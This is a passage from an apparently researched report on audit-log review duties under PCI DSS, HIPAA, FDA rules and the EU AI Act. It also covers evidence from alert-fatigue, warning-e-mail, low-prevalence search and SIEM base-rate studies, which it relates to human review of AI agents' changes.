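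Spies took much longer to discover, with a median dwell time of 122 days, and the median was the same for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got inside a company. A company that keeps its logs for 90 days, which Kutscher called standard, would have lost the record of the first entry in more than half of these cases by the time anyone discovered the intruder. Malicious software that Mandiant calls BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for almost 400 days, longer than the twelve months of logs that the card industry requires. Some espionage groups also work from routers and other network devices that security software does not normally monitor, so there may be few records for a victim to read.

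## 2004 to 2026: rules make log review a duty

In 2008 Verizon concluded that most organisations had the tools to read their logs but no set procedure for doing so. The payment card industry was by then trying to impose one through a standard known as PCI DSS, which the PCI Security Standards Council now maintains. The first version, copyrighted by Visa and dated 15 December 2004, covered every network device, server and application that was part of a company's card data systems or connected to them.

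By 2010 the standard's Requirement 10.6 read "Review logs for all system components at least daily." Chuvakin (2010), in *Complete PCI DSS Log Review Procedures*, described how an analyst could do this by comparing the previous day's logs with a baseline, an accumulated picture of what the logs normally contain. Chuvakin assumed staff would do this every day. Only the firm's assessor, an outside specialist who judges whether the firm complies, could approve less frequent reviews.

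### From reading every log to following up alerts

Version 3 of the standard, released in November 2013, narrowed the daily review duty. Firms still had to review all "security events" every day, along with the logs of systems that handled card data, were critical or performed security functions. They could review other logs less often, based on their own risk assessment.

Many companies were unsure what "daily" meant, with some taking it to mean every business day and others every calendar day, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016). A firm that reviews logs only on business days leaves Friday evening's entries unread for about 60 hours. The Council set the limit at 24 hours, describing this as an allowance for firms that couldn't monitor their logs in real time. It added that many organisations, including some with mature security strategies,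 still struggled to meet the limit.

Many organisations assumed that "review" meant a person had to go through the log, but the Council said that firms could use programs to collect entries, sort them and raise alerts.

Each firm decides for itself what counts as a security event and which systems are critical. The standard does list seven kinds of activity that firms must record:

- access to card data by individual users
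- anything done with administrator privileges
- access to the audit trails
- failed attempts to gain access
- changes to accounts and login methods
- starting, stopping or pausing the logs
- creating or deleting system-level objects

The Council said any of these would probably be a security event if nobody had authorised it. But a log seldom shows authorisation, so the reviewer needs to know the context. A database administrator logging in to the card database is routine, but it looks less so after five failed attempts on the same account. Following up such oddities was a separate duty under version 3. The Council called it one of the most important requirements in the standard and said firms often overlooked it.

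The Council explained that firms had more and more machines producing logs in mismatched formats, and no extra staff to deal with them. Many decided that active monitoring wasn't worth the cost.

Version 4 replaced version 3 in March 2024 and renumbered the review duties.

| Version 3 | Version 4 | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6.1 | 10.4.1 | Review security events and the logs of the most important systems at least once a day |
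| none | 10.4.1.1 | Use automated mechanisms to review logs; mandatory since 31 March 2025 |
| 10.6.2 | 10.4.2 | Review the logs of other systems periodically |
| 10.6.3 | 10.4.3 | Address the exceptions and anomalies that the review finds |

The guidance for 10.4.1, as Securitm reproduces it, settles the old argument about "daily" by recommending checks every day of the year, including holidays. The "other systems" in 10.4.2 might include stock-control systems, print servers and some workstations, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* The firm chooses how often to review the logs of these systems and must justify that frequency in a written risk analysis.

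The biggest change in version 4 is requirement 10.4.1.1, which makes firms use software for the review. Version 3 only allowed it. In practice, a program examines the entries and people deal with whatever it flags, so the standard still needs a person's attention mainly for 10.4.3, the duty to follow up. If the program's rules miss something, nobody has a clear duty to notice. The tax agency's EARL had the same weakness, since a rule that compared surnames couldn't catch someone looking up a neighbour.

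Tripwire, which sells security software, thought the long lead time before the rule became mandatory showed that the Council understood how hard these programs are to adjust. A program that flags every trivial event can produce millions of alerts, which defeats its purpose.

### What an assessor can check

An assessor tests the daily rule by reading the firm's procedures, observing the process and interviewing staff. WithPCI's *10.4.1.1 Automated mechanisms are used to perform audit log reviews* describes an even narrower test, in which the assessor examines the review mechanism and asks staff about it to verify that it is automated.

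Suppose an assessor visits a hotel chain whose written procedure makes an analyst responsible for clearing the alert queue each morning. The assessor watches her look at 40 alerts and close them all as harmless, and she explains clearly how she does it. The chain passes. But nobody, including the assessor, knows whether any of the 40 was a real problem. He also can't tell whether she takes as much care when nobody is watching, because the record would look the same if she closed the alerts without reading them.

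The assessor could learn a little more from the firm's records of past investigations. These would show that somebody followed up certain alerts, but not whether the dismissed alerts, or events that never triggered one, deserved attention.

Digital Transactions quoted Verizon as writing that a pass proves only that the company "was able to demonstrate compliance at that moment", and only for the sample of sites and systems that the assessor checked.

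Penetration tests, which the standard requires at least once a year and after any significant change, could measure how attentive log reviewers are. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests using the tests to check monitoring but does not require it. A firm that did so would know exactly what the tester had done and when, so it could treat each action as a seeded test entry and count how many its reviewers reported. The count would be too high if the reviewers knew the date of the test, but it would still be better evidence of their attention than an interview.

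Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* criticizes the whole standard on similar grounds. It says that version 3.2.1, the last before version 4, did not explicitly require firms to test how well their controls worked, and that many firms took a "fire and forget" approach to them.

### How many firms comply

Requirement 10 covers all of logging, including recording, clocks, storage and review. Verizon checked whether the breach victims it investigated had met the requirement, while the later report covers firms that had routine assessments.

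| Group | Year | Share meeting Requirement 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach victims | 2008 | 5% |
| Breach victims | 2009 | 30% |
| Breach victims | 2010 | 11% |
| Breach victims | 2011 | 11% |
| Victims with at least 1,000 employees | 2011 | 43% |
| Assessed firms | 2022 | 70.6% |
| Assessed firms | 2023 | 60.3% |

The 43% is based on very few companies. It is probably three firms out of seven, because nearly all of Verizon's percentages for large victims, across the standard's twelve requirements, are multiples of one-seventh.

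The figures for assessed firms come from interim assessments, which are held some months before the official annual one and show which controls have lapsed since the firm last passed. Verizon gathered the figures from its own assessors and five other companies, and doesn't claim that they represent all firms. The sample is small. Every 2023 figure for an individual logging control is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests 65 assessment reports, and the 2022 figures suggest 35.

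Nearly all of the assessed organisations had passed before, yet in 2023 about 40% had let some part of their logging lapse. That year 14.3% met the entire standard, down from a peak of 55.4% in 2016. Verizon thought the extra work of moving to version 4 had probably contributed to the latest fall.

Firms did better on log review than on logging as a whole. The old daily-review control, 10.6, was in place at 89.2% of the firms in 2023 and 88.6% in 2022. That is roughly 7 failures out of 65 firms and 4 out of 35, so the difference is too small to show an improvement.

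Other controls in the same group give a better idea of what assessments pick up. In 2023, 98.5% of firms had the required written policies for monitoring access, but only 84.6% kept their logs for the required year, down from 97.1% in 2022. Retention probably scored lower than daily review because an assessor can see at once that three months of logs are missing, but can't tell from a log whether anyone read it. Firms are unlikely to find storing logs harder than reviewing them carefully every day, since storage is cheap and needs little attention.

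These assessments applied version 3.2.1, under which automated review was optional, so they don't show whether making it compulsory has helped.

### Why the victims' figures don't prove that the rule works

The gap between 11% of victims and 60% of assessed firms does not show that following the logging rules prevents breaches. As with unread logs, the victims' figure means little without the one for similar firms that had no breach.

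Suppose that a share *v* of breach victims met Requirement 10, and a share *p* of all comparable firms did. The risk of a breach for a compliant firm, divided by the risk for a non-compliant one, is then:

*v*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *v*)*p*)

With *v* at 11%, the answer depends on *p*. If 60% of comparable firms complied, the compliant ones would be breached about a twelfth as often as the others. If 20% did, they would be breached half as often. If 11% did, both groups would be breached equally often, and if 5% did, compliant firms would be breached more than twice as often.

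The 60% is a poor estimate of *p* because it describes firms in 2023 that paid for an outside assessment, while most of the 2011 victims were small merchants. Verizon noted that many of these merchants had not completed even the self-assessment that the standard allows small businesses to use. The large victims are more like the assessed firms. Putting their 43% into the formula gives compliant firms about half the risk of non-compliant ones, but if one more of the seven large victims had complied, the result would be almost nine-tenths.

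The victims had also failed many other requirements. In 2011 only 29% had met the firewall requirement and 42% the one on changing default passwords. A restaurant that leaves the factory password on its payment system is an easy target whether or not anyone reads the logs. Requirement 10 also has many parts, so some victims may have failed it because their clocks were wrong or their logs didn't go back far enough.

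Verizon's investigators concluded that, in nearly every case, such large departures from the standard were a major factor in the breach. This deserves some weight because they had seen the evidence in each case, but their judgement is about the standard as a whole, not log review specifically. According to Verizon's clients, 4% of the breach victims had complied with the whole standard at their last assessment.

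### Hospitals and drug factories

The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is vaguer. It requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, and to respond to security incidents that they suspect or know about. They must also have procedures to "regularly review" records such as audit logs and access reports, but the rule doesn't define "regularly".

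The US Department of Health and Human Services has enforced this duty. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid to settle a case with the department. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patients' records day after day, and nobody had noticed. The department found that Memorial had not regularly reviewed records of system activity, even though its own risk analyses had identified the problem. The case began because Memorial reported the breach. A hospital that neglects its logs but never discovers a breach is much less likely to attract the department's attention, so penalties fall mainly on hospitals whose neglect has already done damage.

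US drug manufacturing regulations require a firm's quality unit to review a batch's production and control records before the firm releases the batch for sale. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity treats the audit trail as part of those records. It recommends that whoever reviews the data also review the trail of changes to it, which it compares to checking the crossings-out on a paper form. If the regulations specify when to review the data, the same timing applies to the trail. Otherwise, the firm should decide how often to review the trail based on the data's importance and possible effect on the product.

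This arrangement has two advantages over a daily review of everything. The reviewer sees each change next to the result it affected, such as a laboratory value altered after the first test failed, which gives some of the context that a security analyst often lacks. The batch also has to wait for the review, so someone will notice a missed one. But the reviewer can sign without reading carefully, and the signature still releases the batch. The FDA inspects factories and publishes warning letters, so, unlike the health department in the Memorial case, it can find a neglected audit trail before anyone reports harm.

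The European Union's equivalent is Annex 11 to its good manufacturing practice rules, which covers computerised systems. The 2011 version asks firms to consider, based on a risk assessment, having their systems record every relevant change and deletion. It also asks them to document the reason for each one and review the audit trails regularly. The European Commission published a much longer draft revision for consultation in July 2025.

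### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets logging duties specifically for AI systems, but only for those it classes as high-risk. These generally include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain products. The accounts agent at Okafor's firm, which was asked to correct a postal address, would not be classed as high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider, which developed the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database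 searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log for any other system could meet the Act's general requirements and still omit the values before and after a change.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is longer than the 122 days that the typical spy in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undiscovered, but much shorter than the time it took to discover the spies in the longest cases.

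The EU AI Act doesn't expressly require anyone to review the logs at set intervals. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions, and must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents.

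A duty to read the logs could therefore arise indirectly. If the provider's instructions tell deployers to check the logs every week, a deployer that never opens them is breaking the rules. If the instructions say only that staff should watch the system's output for errors, the deployer may be able to comply without opening a log. Providers must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, but a description of how to do this is not an instruction to do it. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and logs are one possible source.

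The table compares the rules by what they require an organisation to record, to read and to act on.

| Rule | Duty to record | Duty to read | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, version 4 | Listed kinds of activity, kept for a year | Daily for the most important systems, using automated tools; others at an interval the firm justifies | Address exceptions and anomalies |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems with electronic patient information | "Regularly" | Respond to suspected or known incidents |
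| US drug manufacturing rules and FDA guidance | Who created, changed or deleted data, and when | Alongside the data, before release of the batch where the rules require it | Investigate unexplained discrepancies |
| EU Annex 11, 2011 version | Relevant changes and deletions, depending on risk, with reasons | Regularly | Report and assess incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, kept for at least six months | None expressly; monitor the system as the provider instructs | Warn the provider and authorities of a risk, and suspend use |

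The AI Act's duties have not yet taken effect. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, whether a European company keeps its agents' change records depends mostly on its own policy and on other rules that cover the systems the agents work in. For example, if an agent changes settings on a server that handles card payments, PCI DSS already requires the company to log the change and review the log within a day.

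## 2005 to 2022: trials of forced acknowledgment, written reasons and follow-up

Rules alone can't ensure that people pay attention to warnings and records, and researchers have tested several ways of making them do so. Most of the trials took place in hospitals, where software warns doctors thousands of times a year and records what each doctor does next. Researchers can therefore give one group a different warning and compare the results. Only one of the trials below used an audit trail, and none used records of AI agents' changes.

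### How often doctors override a warning

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's other drugs and displays an alert if two of them could interact badly. The doctor can usually override the alert and order the drug anyway. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of them, give or take about seven points. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed, but *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a peer-reviewed paper published in 2020, reports a similar range of 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert.

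A doctor who overrides an alert about two drugs may have read it and known that the patient has taken both safely for years. Across the studies in the 2020 review, expert assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Assessors on the same study mostly agreed with one another, so the spread probably comes from real differences between hospitals and alerts.

The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts don't show whether they followed the advice either. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reason, given in 33% of overrides, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". In another 27.1%, the doctor said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Both sound like ways of taking the advice.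 Doctors could therefore have set the advice aside for anywhere from about 37% of alerts, if they all did as they said, to 92%, if none did, and the hospital's record of overrides would look the same.

Many overrides are sensible because many alerts are useless. Between 2019 and 2021, doctors at the teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists offered advice on 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of that advice, or about 25 recommendations for every 1,000 overrides reviewed. One combination of two blood-thinning drugs produced almost half the alerts, much as one surname rule produced most of the IRS's leads.

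Alerts that doctors mostly dismiss can still be useful, because the one doctor in five who heeds an alert may avoid a mistake. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. There is less evidence about patients' health, as only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes.

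### A warning that demands an answer

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether clinicians are less likely to dismiss an alert when they must respond to it. Both groups received an alert about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with painkillers of the ibuprofen family. One group got a commercial alert that needed no reply, and the other got an alert that required one. The clinicians who had to reply were no less likely to prescribe the two together.

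The same team tried a much stricter alert for warfarin and an antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe the alert as "nearly hard-stop". Hospital pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing it. The new alert refused the order and called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could override it by telephoning the pharmacy or by typing that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They typed that reason only seven times.

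Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals to the block or to the usual telephone call. They counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the same drug within ten minutes.

Clinicians who faced the block reordered after 83 of 194 alerts, or 43%. Clinicians in the control group reordered after 128 of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, or 86.5%. So the block halved reordering. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds, which fall much further than the probability when an outcome is this common.

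The ten-minute limit may also make the block look more effective than it was. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after an order and the clinician then cancelled the drug, the order would still have counted as a failure. The block worked best in its first three months and its effect then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The alert also disrupted the treatment of four of the 52 patients whose orders it blocked, or about one in 13. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient was not given it to prevent infection, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board stopped the trial early. Before the trial started, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group.

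A block delays every order, even when the clinician has a good reason for it, and relies on someone else, here a pharmacist, to handle exceptions quickly. The trial didn't measure how many bleeds the block prevented, so it can't show whether the block did more good than harm.

### Written reasons and comparison with colleagues

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested milder devices on doctors who prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different combinations of three:

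- suggested alternatives, in which the software proposed treatments other than antibiotics
- accountable justification, in which the software asked the doctor to write a reason for the antibiotic, which went into the patient's record
- peer comparison, a monthly e-mail that compared the doctor's prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed least

Inappropriate prescribing fell more in practices with written reasons or peer comparison than in practices without them. Suggested alternatives had no reliable effect. 2 Minute Medicine, a news service for doctors, pointed out that testing so many combinations of interventions left only about four to seven practices in each group. Return visits rose modestly where doctors had both written reasons and peer comparison, which could mean that a few patients had needed an antibiotic they didn't get.

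*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same devices, shows why the comparison group matters. During the pilot year, prescribing for conditions that don't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%. But the researchers could not attribute the fall to any of the devices, because doctors without a given device improved about as much. All the doctors had completed a training module and presumably knew that their prescriptions were being counted. A clinic that introduced written reasons on its own and compared one year with the next would have credited them with a reduction of almost 80%.

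Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reported that inappropriate prescribing rose, compared with the control practices, in the year after the researchers removed the interventions. The effect of peer comparison lasted longest. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers thought this might be because doctors had come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity.

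These reasons seem to have worked better than the ones doctors give for overriding drug alerts. One likely explanation is that any colleague who opens the patient's file can read the reason, and writing "patient asked for it" there would be embarrassing. A doctor who chooses "Will Monitor as Recommended" only has to get past the alert. No trial here compared the two kinds of reason directly, and the patients, drugs and doctors were all different.

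### A warning e-mail the same night

The trial closest to log review concerned hospital staff who looked at patients' records without permission, a problem similar to browsing at the IRS. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 such employees between January and July 2018. The centre randomly selected 219 of them to receive an e-mail on the night of the access. The e-mail said that the system had identified them opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no e-mail.

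| | E-mail | No e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| of which involved the same patient as before | 4 | 313 |

The difference is very large, and nobody in the study was disciplined until it had ended. The e-mail was inexpensive, and the centre still uses it.

Some details limit what the trial proves. Jiang and colleagues call it nonrandomized, although they say that the centre chose the recipients at random. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals, so he had an interest in the result. And 96% of the repeat violations involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the e-mail stopped employees from reopening that patient's record, but much weaker evidence that it stopped them from opening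 other patients' records. Only 13 repeat violations in the control group involved a different patient, and a handful of employees could have committed them all.

The e-mails' effect depended on accurate detection. The hospital later confirmed that every access in the study was a violation, whereas few of the IRS's EARL leads were worth pursuing. A hospital that sent a warning for every doubtful access would accuse many innocent nurses, who might soon ignore the e-mails, as doctors often ignore drug alerts.

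Employees learned from the e-mail that somebody was using the audit trail, and the National Computer Security Center considered that knowledge essential for deterrence. Employees who got no e-mail had good reason to conclude that nobody was looking at the trail.

### Steps that make people think before accepting AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied whether an interface can stop people from accepting wrong advice. They recruited people online and kept 199 after excluding those who had answered carelessly or seen only designs outside the study. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions, and its choice of ingredient was right 75% of the time.

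Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Results for these three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove, where guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

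| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice after an extra step | 57% | 27% |

On the meals where the AI was wrong, the extra step cut the share of people who followed its advice from 64% to 48%. Nearly half still followed it, and they did much worse than people who had no AI.

The extra step brought no overall gain. It made people somewhat better at rejecting bad advice and somewhat worse at accepting good advice. A quarter of the scored meals had wrong advice, so the table implies that on meals with correct advice, people were right about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once and about 67% when they had to take the extra step. Whether such a step helps overall depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an agent is wrong in one change out of 200, a step that makes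 a person doubt the other 199 could easily do more harm than good.

Participants found the designs with the extra step more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. The extra step helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. On the full task of picking both the ingredient and the best replacement, it produced a clear improvement only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

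### Why careful people miss rare things

People who are trying hard also miss problems when the problems are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, and many experimenters have since found the same. The target is typically a letter T among Ls, a weapon in an X-rayed bag, or a tumour on a scan, and the experimenter changes only how often it appears. Making the target rarer can raise the share of targets people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

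People could be missing more because they see less well, or because they have become readier to say that nothing is there. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of targets a person finds, and *F* is the share of harmless pictures in which the person wrongly reports a target. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well the person tells targets from everything else, and the criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they want before reporting a target.

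Someone who finds 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of other pictures has a *d′* of about 2.56 and a *c* of 0. If they can still tell targets from other pictures equally well but need stronger evidence before reporting one, *d′* stays the same and *c* rises. At a *c* of 0.8, they find only 68% of targets and raise a false alarm on 2% of other pictures.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity shifts *c* a great deal and has no reliable effect on *d′*. Radiologists and airport screeners were no less susceptible to the shift than novices. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, so studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, and the true shift may be smaller than the average.

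People who were told after every picture whether they had been right shifted further, probably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Log reviewers rarely learn whether an entry they dismissed was harmless, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. In some experiments where people sorted items without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and they began to count borderline items as the rare kind. A reviewer who drifted that way would flag more and more harmless entries.

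In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed missed rare targets mainly to thoughts drifting from the task.

Attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly failed to stop them missing rare targets more often than common ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these attempts. Forcing people to wait before answering did not solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Filming them improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets stayed the same. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

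Asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was there, did remove the effect. But people then pick a suspect in every picture, so an airport would have to open every bag. When other researchers added a second question, whether the suspect really was a target, the effect came back.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the software reveals at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training. Airports use these seeded test entries mainly to train and monitor staff, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether seeding also helps people find real targets.

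In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 pictures. Only 10% of the pictures contained a T, and the students got no feedback on their answers. Half of the students also saw 50 extra pictures, scattered through the session, that all contained a T. After each extra picture, the computer circled the T in red. The extra pictures raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Students who saw them found more of the real targets, and their false alarms stayed below about 2%. Grouping 50 extra pictures in one burst, half of them with a target, worked about as well. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts also helped people find more targets but led to more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

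In the next experiment, 160 people looked for two targets, T and O. When all the seeded pictures contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. The benefit for each target grew with its share of the seeded pictures.

Becker and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 32 people to find out why. With seeding, people found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, but they did not look at more items before giving up. They looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the seeded pictures. In a final experiment, seeing more targets seemed to be enough to produce the improvement, even without feedback.

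So seeding mostly teaches people what to look for. A screener who catches every fake gun has shown that he looks at the images and recognises guns, but he might still miss something that the software never inserts. His score is still good evidence of attention, because he doesn't know when a test is coming.

### From prescriptions and pictures to records

Most of these trials measured how people acted, not whether they had opened and understood a warning or record.

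| Device | Opening | Understanding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that requires a reply | Appears unasked | Not measured | No better than a passive alert |
| Near-total block | Appears unasked | Not measured | Fewer repeat orders, some treatment delayed |
| Written reason | Appears unasked | Not measured | Less inappropriate prescribing while in use |
| Warning e-mail | Not measured | Not measured | Far fewer repeat violations |
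| Extra step before AI advice | Advice appears, in one version only on request | Better on wrong advice, perhaps worse on right advice | Fewer people follow wrong advice |
| Seeded test images | Searcher must look at every picture | More targets found if they resemble the seeds | Not measured |

The evidence is weakest in the column on opening records, the step where audit trails usually fail. The drug alerts appeared while doctors were already working on the order, and the searchers had agreed to look at every picture. None of the trials tested how to get people to open records they could ignore, as the IRS's managers and Verizon's clients could.

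The results on prescriptions probably apply best to changes an AI agent hasn't made yet. An approval prompt in a coding agent, for example, stops an action until a person agrees to it. The Pennsylvania trial suggests that such prompts might have a strong effect at first and a weaker one later, and might harm some people whose requests were proper. If the agent has already made the change, a required click or written reason comes too late to prevent it, though it may still lead someone to reverse it.

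The hospital's e-mails were based on an audit trail and went to the people who had broken the rule. An e-mail telling M. Okafor that an agent had replaced a customer's invoice address would go to someone who didn't make the change and may not know about it, so it couldn't shame or frighten the agent into behaving better. It might still be useful if Okafor opened it and recognised the address as wrong, but the hospital trial is no evidence of that.

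The effect of rarity has been found with letters, shapes, household objects, baggage and medical scans, and among professionals, so it probably affects people reading records at least somewhat. However, none of the 62 comparisons used a written log. In most of them, the target appeared in 2% to 5% of pictures, and an agent's harmful changes may be much rarer.

The searchers also knew what they were looking for and could recognize a T on sight. The wrong invoice address in Okafor's records looks like any other address, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the request to spot the error. Seeded test entries could teach the firm's reviewers to make that comparison for each new address. But Becker and colleagues' evidence suggests that this training would probably not make them better at noticing that an agent had deleted a customer's discount.

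## 2013 to 2024: automated alerts take the place of reading

Few large organisations now expect anyone to read their logs from start to finish. Software scans the entries, and people look only at the ones it flags. James P. Anderson Co. proposed this for a single client in 1980, and the tax agency's EARL did it for one system in the 1990s. By 2013, big companies were doing it across whole networks. That year the retailer Target failed to act on alerts it received during a theft of 40 million payment card numbers.

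### From log entry to alert

The people who deal with alerts usually work in a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks on its own organisation or on paying customers. Its main tool is typically a security information and event management system, the kind that one of Verizon's clients left running with nobody to look after it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people from seven centres and found that they worked in much the same way:

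1. The system gathers logs from servers, network equipment and security tools, along with background information such as the results of scans for known weaknesses.
2. It puts the entries into a common format, so that it can compare entries from different machines.
3. It checks the entries against a set of rules and raises an alert when some of them match.
4. An analyst decides whether the alert points to a real problem.

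Some rules describe known attacks, and others flag activity that is unusual for a particular user or machine, as the 1980 design did. Rules can also combine entries that look harmless separately. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an account has five failed logins and then, within ten minutes, a successful one from a country where its owner has never worked. If the failures are in one system's log and the success is in another's, a person reading either log may not notice anything. But the rule would miss an intruder who has stolen the password and types it correctly the first time.

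Someone has to write these rules and keep adjusting them. A manager told Alahmadi and colleagues that his centre went through old alerts with its customers to ask which ones they wanted. Customers would sometimes reply, in his words, that "we sort of want to know about this but we sort of don't."

Somebody still has to open and understand each alert. Screening therefore helps only if the list of alerts is much shorter than the log and contains enough real problems for people to take it seriously.

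### Why rare intrusions make for bad alerts

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how accurate the screening would have to be. His example was an office with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, whose computers kept roughly the audit trails that the Orange Book required at class C2. He estimated that they would produce a million audit records a day, or about 40,000 per user. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving ten records on average, a figure he based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs.

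The base rate is then 20 in 1,000,000. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of intrusion records that the program flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged records that are real is:

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A detector that misses nothing flags all 20 intrusion records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it also flags about 10 of the 999,980 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged records come from intrusions. The table adds other false-alarm rates and a less capable detector.

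| False-alarm rate | Harmless records flagged per day | Share of flagged records that are real, if the program catches every intrusion record | The same, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

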